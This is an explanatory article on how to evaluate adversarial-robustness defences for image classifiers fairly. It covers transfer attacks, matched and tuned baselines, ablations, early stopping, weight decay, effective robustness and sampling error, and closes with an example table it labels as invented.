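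Dong and colleagues repeated Carlini's criticism and designed their own benchmark to avoid the problem, using each defence's original code and trained models. The original evaluation of the JPEG defence in the table above had the same problem. Its inventors could not compute gradients through the compression step, so they made their attack images using the network without it, and the defended network kept 74% accuracy. Pintor and colleagues found that 78% of the images fooled the undefended network but not the defended one, which triggered the transfer indicator. When they attacked the whole system, using an approximation for the missing gradients, accuracy fell to 1%.

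Transferred examples are still useful as an extra attack. An attacker can use an undefended baseline's gradients to produce images that the baseline misclassifies with high confidence, and these often fool a defended network whose own gradients are masked. Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation this way, by requiring the wrong class's logit to exceed the others by a wide margin on the undistilled network. A defended network isn't robust if transferred images fool it, but resisting them is only weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can study it directly.

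### Which network should the examples come from?

Adversarial examples made on undefended networks can be badly misleading, even as a measure of transfer attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models, with the defended models taken from RobustBench. For each data set, the attacks used several undefended networks and three defended ones as sources. The defended sources were the weakest, median and strongest under a direct AutoAttack. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the target networks lost, averaged over the nine attacks.

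| Target networks | Undefended sources | Weakest defended source | Median defended source | Strongest defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.43 | 14.72 | 20.85 | 22.23 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.54 | 7.15 | 9.00 | 8.27 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.21 | 5.36 | 8.16 | 7.75 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.70 | 3.41 | 4.22 | 4.38 |

Attacks worked best when the source and target networks were both defended or both undefended. With undefended sources only, a defence on CIFAR-10 would seem to cut the loss of accuracy from 71 points to less than 3. With the median defended source, the loss is 9 points. The defence still prevents most of the damage, but the defended networks lose about three and a half times as much accuracy as one would expect from the undefended sources. An attacker would choose the best attack available, which makes the difference larger. The most damaging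 attack on defended CIFAR-10 networks lowered their accuracy by 4.61 points with undefended sources and by 17.19 with a defended one, which is 3.73 times as much.

The larger figure still understates what a direct attack can do. At that figure, the defended networks keep about 70% accuracy on average, while the PGD-trained wide network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at the same budget.

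The pattern had exceptions. Two weak attacks did slightly better against defended ImageNet networks when the source was undefended. Another attack, LGV, fooled undefended CIFAR-10 networks almost as well with the strongest defended source as with undefended ones. Before attacking, LGV trains its source network further at a high learning rate, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this removes the effect of adversarial training.

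A defended source apparently doesn't have to be very robust. In a follow-up on CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues took ten defended networks that spanned the range of robustness and used each to attack the other defended networks. For every attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and the damage was between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten sources are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the result suggests that a researcher can use any available adversarially trained network, as Carlini and colleagues advised in 2019, alongside the undefended baseline.

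## Which baselines make a comparison between defences fair?

Readers can judge a defence's score under an effective attack only by comparing it with another network's score. The right network for the comparison depends on the research question.

| Compare the defence with | To find out |
|---|---|
| A matched undefended model | How much robustness the defence adds and how much clean accuracy it costs |
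| The same defence with parts removed | Which part causes the gain |
| Well-tuned adversarial training | Whether the defence beats existing practice |
| A cheap alternative, such as noise augmentation | Whether anything so elaborate is needed |

A study that compares a new defence only with an undefended network can mislead even if every number it reports is correct. At the usual perturbation budgets, an undefended network's accuracy under attack is close to zero, so almost any adversarially trained network beats it by tens of percentage points, even one that is worse than the method it is meant to replace.

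### Sabre

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) criticised Sabre, a defence accepted that year at a leading security conference. Sabre processes each image and then passes it to an adversarially trained network. According to Carlini, the Sabre paper reported 30% accuracy for ordinary PGD training on MNIST at ε = 0.3 because its implementation of that training was incorrect. Carlini puts the right figure at over 90% in one place and about 89% in another, which fits the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017. A defence with 80% accuracy would seem to add 50 points to the 30% baseline, even though it would be about ten points worse than correctly implemented PGD training.

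Readers who knew the earlier result could have spotted this error. When a researcher reruns a well-known method and scores 60 points below the published result, the most likely explanation is a bug, and the researcher should find it before making any comparisons.

Sabre's paper also compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defence that researchers had broken in February 2020, two months after its publication. Beating a broken defence is little evidence of robustness. Sabre's developers didn't try the attack that broke ME-Net on their own defence, though doing so would have made the comparison more useful.

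The Sabre paper had no ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. Sabre's final stage was already an adversarially trained network, so readers couldn't tell whether the image processing added anything. After Carlini reduced the original code's accuracy to 0%, the developers released a version that rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1. His attack on that version succeeded on 21% of images, whereas a 2017 study had reported a 13% success rate against rounding alone. The full defence seemed to do worse than one of its parts, although the two studies may have used different networks.

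A second test avoids that problem by changing only one setting. When Carlini made the same code round to the nearest tenth, his attack succeeded on every image. The robustness had therefore come from the original, coarser rounding, which works on MNIST for the same reason as the pixel thresholds that PGD training learns there.

Removing one part at a time can also mislead. If two parts of a defence each block the same attack, removing either one changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination avoids this mistake. It requires four networks for two parts and eight for three, which is practical when the networks are small.

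### Adversarial training, stopped at the right time

Even a correct implementation of adversarial training can be a weak baseline if training runs too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on the training images kept falling. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off.

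Researchers had claimed that several newer methods improved on PGD training. One of these, TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training with a loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Its developers reported 56.6% robust accuracy for a network they stopped training early. Compared with the final PGD network, TRADES seems to add eight points. Rice and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, but used the PGD network from its best epoch. It scored 57.7%, about one point more than TRADES. When they trained TRADES to the end as well, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

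Picking the epoch with the best test score gives a network an unfair advantage, because the choice depends on the test images. To measure this advantage, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, only 2% of the training data, and used them to choose the epoch for a smaller network. Its robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images, so the advantage was small in this case.

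### Adversarial training with the right settings

The two methods differed in more than stopping time. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed that the PGD network in the early-stopping study, even when trained without early stopping, was much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' original. They compared the training settings in 21 papers on adversarial training and found that weight decay varied by a factor of five, batch size by a factor of eight and the number of epochs by a factor of ten.

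They then varied these settings themselves. The results below are for PGD training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with only the weight decay changed.

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 5.8 points without any new method, while clean accuracy hardly moved. A researcher who chose the weight decay by clean accuracy would have picked 0.0002 and lost 3.5 points of robust accuracy.

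Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES on the same architecture. Combining their results gives four possible comparisons between TRADES and PGD training. Each cell shows the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES minus that of PGD training, in percentage points.

| | TRADES, weight decay 0.0002 (50.94%) | TRADES, weight decay 0.0005 (53.83%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, weight decay 0.0002 (48.72%) | +2.22 | +5.11 |
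| PGD training, weight decay 0.0005 (52.19%) | −1.25 | +1.64 |

TRADES beats PGD training by five points or loses to it by one, depending on the weight decay used for each. With equal weight decay, TRADES wins by about two points, and its clean accuracy is about two points lower. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 for PGD training but compared it with a TRADES result from a network trained with 0.0002. Their finding that PGD training with early stopping had caught up with TRADES was therefore partly due to weight decay. Early stopping still clearly helped PGD training, since the peak and final scores come from the same run.

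The attack used for tuning matters too, because a weaker attack can understate how much robustness a setting loses. One published shortcut weakens the attack during training by stopping it early on some images. On a smaller network, Pang and colleagues found that this raised clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points under ten-step PGD, but by 1.9 points under AutoAttack.

These effects may differ for other data sets and methods. For two faster forms of adversarial training, raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.1 and 1.4 points. The experiment didn't include the small convolutional networks common in robustness studies, so researchers who use them have to tune them separately.

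### Studies without adversarial training

Some studies don't compare their method with adversarial training. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 30 papers from leading software-engineering venues on finding inputs that a neural network gets wrong. Some of these papers then retrain the network on those inputs. That is close to what adversarial training does, so adversarial training is an obvious comparison for any paper that claims to improve robustness. The survey treated the comparison as applicable to eight papers, and none of them included it. Of the other 22, 21 didn't aim to improve robustness and one predated effective adversarial training.

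Nine of the 30 papers retrained a network, and seven of those didn't check whether extra training alone would have given the same improvement. Ghamizi and colleagues measured how much such controls matter, using 1,000 test images and an undefended wide residual network for CIFAR-10. One of the methods they tested selects retraining inputs by neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the inputs activate.

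| Retraining | Clean | Corrupted | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, 40 more epochs | 94.6% | 70.4% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary, with neuron coverage | 93.7% | 62.9% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial | 86.5% | 71.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial, with neuron coverage | 75.1% | 58.9% | 23.8% |

Selecting retraining inputs by neuron coverage gave worse results than the same retraining without it, by 7.5 points on corrupted images for ordinary retraining and by 12.8 points under AutoAttack for adversarial retraining. A comparison with only the original network would not show this, because retraining with neuron coverage still improved on that network by 5.4 and 23.8 points.

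The second loss would not have shown up under a weak attack such as FGSM, where the two adversarially retrained networks scored 68.9% and 67.9%. The PGD results for these networks look unreliable, because plain adversarial retraining scored 85.0% under PGD, well above its FGSM score.

Ghamizi and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that plain adversarial retraining always gave the largest improvement in robustness. On two networks that were already robust, one of the selection methods scored higher under AutoAttack, by 1.4 points on one and 1.7 on the other. With 1,000 test images, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

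### A cheap alternative

A defence can beat an undefended network by a wide margin and still improve only slightly on a much simpler method. For example, in their work on common corruptions, Rusak and colleagues developed adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns to generate the noise that most confuses the classifier while the classifier learns to resist it. They compared it with adding ordinary Gaussian noise to half of the images in each training batch. The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet50 on corrupted ImageNet pictures.

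| Training | All corruptions | Without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise, each pixel independent | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, neighbouring pixels related | 50.4% | 47.0% |

Adversarial noise training with independent pixels scores 11.9 points higher than the undefended network, but only 1.7 points higher than training with Gaussian noise. The second column tests unfamiliar conditions more fairly, since Gaussian noise is itself one of the test corruptions. In that column, the advantage over Gaussian noise training is 0.6 points, and the version with related pixels has no advantage. On corrupted MNIST digits, the two kinds of noise training gave similar results, with a best score of 92.4%.

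A simple alternative needs tuning as much as adversarial training does. Several earlier studies had found that training on noise barely helped against other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that the strength of the noise mattered a great deal, with the best results at a standard deviation of about 0.5. They appear to have chosen this value using the corrupted test images, which would favour the simple method slightly.

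For some threat models, a network trained on noise isn't a strong enough baseline. At the very small ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, a network trained on Gaussian noise kept 28.1% accuracy, while an adversarially trained one kept 58.5%, though its clean accuracy was about 15 points lower, at 60.5%. On MNIST under an ℓ∞ attack, rounding pixels to black or white takes even less computation than training on noise, and it would have been a hard baseline for Sabre to beat.

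### What does a defence cost?

Many papers give the clean accuracy of a defended network but not that of an undefended one. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (July 2026) tried to fill this gap for 186 adversarially trained networks listed on RobustBench. The project subtracts an undefended model's clean accuracy from each defended network's, using several kinds of undefended model as the reference.

Three of the references come from Papers with Code, a public collection of leaderboards: the best model for each data set, the median model, and the median of the top ten. Each is calculated with and without models trained on extra data. A fourth reference is the best model available by the year the defended network appeared, and the last is an undefended model with the same architecture. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, with extra-data models included in the leaderboard references.

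| Undefended reference | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |
| Best by the same year | −11.92 | −7.70 | −29.40 | −17.76 |
| Median of the top ten | −11.79 | −7.50 | −27.19 | −16.73 |
| Median | −11.41 | −7.11 | −24.34 | −9.48 |
| Same architecture, all matches | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |
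| Same architecture, direct matches only | −7.92 | −4.04 | −13.96 | −8.52 |
| Defended networks | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |

The gap to the best model is useful to someone choosing between all available classifiers, but it is a poor measure of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the best model may also have a better architecture or more training data. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, more than a third of the gap disappears when the architectures match. The median depends on which models people happened to submit. On ImageNet, the submitted models range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the low end includes models trained on only a few examples of each class.

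Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 of the 186 networks, but 94 of the matches are proxies, which are undefended models with a related architecture. Excluding the proxies makes the average gap slightly larger on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 points smaller on CIFAR-100, and makes no difference on ImageNet, where every match is direct. These changes don't measure the error from using proxies, because excluding them also changes which networks are compared, and only ten remain on CIFAR-100.

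Some of the proxies look unsuitable. The CIFAR-10 proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a very large network, is a smaller network with 95.34% accuracy. WideResNet-28-10 is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16 but is listed at 96.0%, so the proxy probably understates how much the defence reduces accuracy.

On CIFAR-100 the error seems to go the other way, overstating the gap. The most robust network there has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a reported gap of 20.21 points, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That is the proxy's CIFAR-10 score. Its CIFAR-100 score should be far lower, since WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on that data set. Using 80.75% as the reference would shrink the gap to 5.6 points. The average gap of 13.96 points from direct matches is therefore more credible than the 17.47 from all matches. Some figure captions also contain errors. According to one, no defended CIFAR-10 network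 exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.

Even directly matched defended and undefended networks share only their architecture. Bunzel took the undefended accuracies from public model collections and from the papers that introduced the architectures, so the training recipes differ. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ group also used extra data, which could raise their clean accuracy and hide some of the accuracy lost to the defence. Someone studying a small network can avoid these problems by also training the matched undefended model, which takes a fraction of the computation of adversarial training.

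### Comparing a model with the trend

Clean accuracy can also distort comparisons on shifted data, meaning test images that differ from the training images in ways no attacker chose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses five.

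To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 78 trained without any method meant to improve robustness. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the ordinary models' accuracy followed almost exactly from their accuracy on the original. The relationship was a straight line once they had transformed each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that this trend predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

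$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\right)$$

A model on the trend line scores zero. Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which compares a defended model f′ directly with the undefended model f it came from:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f')-\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

Suppose the trend predicts 64% shifted accuracy for a model with 76% ordinary accuracy, and 47% for a model with 62%. An undefended network has 76% ordinary accuracy and 64% shifted accuracy, which puts it on the trend. After adversarial training, its ordinary accuracy is 62% and its shifted accuracy is 55%. The trained network's effective robustness is +8 points, because the trend predicts only 47% shifted accuracy at its ordinary accuracy. Its relative robustness is −9 points, because the undefended network had 64% shifted accuracy, so the undefended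 network is the better choice for anyone who cares about accuracy on the shifted images.

One of the real tests scored models on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for ResNet50 models the average relative robustness was −8.5. Taori and colleagues call a method useful only if both numbers are positive.

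Effective robustness depends on a reliable trend between clean and robust accuracy, which small networks don't always show. Undefended MNIST networks with almost the same clean accuracy can differ by 15 points on corrupted digits, so clean accuracy is a poor predictor of how well they handle corruption. Under a strong attack at the usual budget, ordinary networks score close to zero whatever their clean accuracy. The trend is then flat, and effective robustness is nearly the same as robust accuracy.

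The measure is more promising for CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images, or at very small attack budgets. A researcher wouldn't need 78 architectures to try it. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet training images, accuracy fell on both the original and the newly collected test sets, but the models stayed on the trend relating the two. Training one small network on several subsets of the data might therefore produce a usable trend line, although the researcher would have to check that ordinary networks of other sizes also fall on it.

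### What to hold fixed

Each row of the table gives a condition that two networks should share and an example of how much the result changed when that condition differed.

| Condition | Effect of a difference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 5.8 points under AutoAttack | Pang and colleagues |
| Batch size | 6.4 points under PGD for a batch four times as large, or 1.1 if the learning rate grows in proportion | Pang and colleagues |
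| Optimiser | 4.5 points under AutoAttack between Adam and gradient descent with momentum | Pang and colleagues |
| Choice of epoch | 8.2 points under PGD between the best epoch and the last | Rice and colleagues |
| Training data | 6.5 points under PGD from 500,000 extra unlabelled images | Rice and colleagues |
| Length of training | 12.9 points on corrupted images from 40 more epochs | Ghamizi and colleagues |
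| Separate test images | 12.3 points under AutoAttack when retraining used the test images | Ghamizi and colleagues |
| Threat model | 55 points under AutoAttack between budgets of 1/255 and 8/255 | Suresh and colleagues |

A matched undefended model shares the defended network's settings by definition, but when a new defence is compared with adversarial training, each method may need its own settings. Pang and colleagues found, for example, that networks with certain activation functions did much worse with the weight decay that suited ReLU networks, and they used a tenth of it for those. The researcher should tune both methods equally, trying the same number of settings for each over an equally wide range.

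A defence can appear better than its baseline by chance alone if the researcher tries more settings for it. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, but robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.5 points above average. If the researcher tries 20 settings for the defence and one for the baseline, the defence gains an advantage of about 1.5 points. Retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this advantage.

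Model selection should follow the same rule for both methods and use images kept out of both training and the final test. For defended networks, the rule has to include accuracy under attack, because clean accuracy barely changes with some of the settings that matter most.

The threat model should be the same for every defence compared, including the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. Each defence still needs its own adaptive attack, and the researcher should work as hard at breaking the new defence as at breaking the baseline.

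### Chance differences

Robust accuracy on a finite test set is an estimate. If a network's true accuracy under an attack is p and the researcher tests n randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images, 1.6 on 1,000 and 5 on 100. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a score of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 53%. The standard error of the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of images is about 1.4 times as large.

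Researchers usually test both networks on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise because only the images on which the networks disagree affect the difference. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 80 fool only network B and 50 fool only network A. Network A is ahead by 30 images, or 3 points. The standard error of this difference is about √(80 + 50) = 11.4 images, or 1.1 points, compared with about 2.2 points if the networks were tested on separate sets of 1,000 images. Readers can't do this calculation if a study reports only the two accuracies.

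Sampling error applies only to the particular networks that the researcher trained. Training them again with different seeds can also change the scores, and testing on more images doesn't reduce that variation. With a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES led PGD training by 1.64 points on 10,000 images, more than twice the standard error. But Pang and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so the lead could still come from a lucky training run.

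A "±" in a results table may measure something other than the variation between training runs. Rice and colleagues report the final error of their CIFAR-10 network as 51.4% ± 0.41, but they averaged over the last five epochs of training. The ± therefore describes how much the score moved near the end of a run, which may be much less than the difference between separate runs. Taori and colleagues' 99.5% confidence intervals cover only sampling error.

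Ghamizi and colleagues argue that repeating experiments is hardly worthwhile, because the standard deviation over five repeats of their own was below 1%. However, their networks all started from pretrained weights, so the repeats left out much of the variation that comes from training from scratch. The clean accuracy of Srisakaokul and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network differed by 3.6 points between evaluations. Even a standard deviation of one point would be too large to ignore when methods differ by one or two points.

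### A hypothetical comparison

Suppose a researcher adds a smoothing layer to a small CIFAR-10 network and trains the network on PGD examples. The researcher tries 12 settings each for the full defence, PGD training and noise augmentation, and uses held-out images to choose the settings for each. The undefended network and the two networks that each lack one part of the defence use the full defence's settings. Each figure is the average of five training runs, tested on 10,000 images with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack at a perturbation size of 8/255. All the numbers are invented.

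| Network | Clean | Robust | Standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched undefended model | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Tuned noise augmentation | 78.5% | 2.0% | 0.3 |
| Smoothing layer only | 77.5% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| PGD training only, with the defence's settings | 66.0% | 31.0% | 0.9 |
| Full defence | 64.0% | 34.0% | 0.8 |
| Tuned PGD training | 67.0% | 34.5% | 0.7 |

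Compared with the undefended model, the full defence raises robust accuracy by 34 points and lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. Noise augmentation lowers clean accuracy much less but gives almost no protection at this budget, so it can't replace the full defence.

Most of the gain comes from PGD training. The smoothing layer has almost no effect alone, but it adds 3 points when combined with PGD training at the same settings. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is √((0.8² + 0.9²)/5), or about 0.5 points, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it.

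Tuned PGD training scores half a point higher than the full defence. That difference is about as large as its standard error, so these runs don't show a difference in robustness. PGD training's clean accuracy is 3 points higher. If clean accuracy varies between runs by about 0.4 points, this gap is more than ten times its standard error.

The researcher should therefore leave out the smoothing layer and tune PGD training instead. A paper without the last row would have correctly reported a 34-point gain over the undefended model and an ablation in which the new layer helped.
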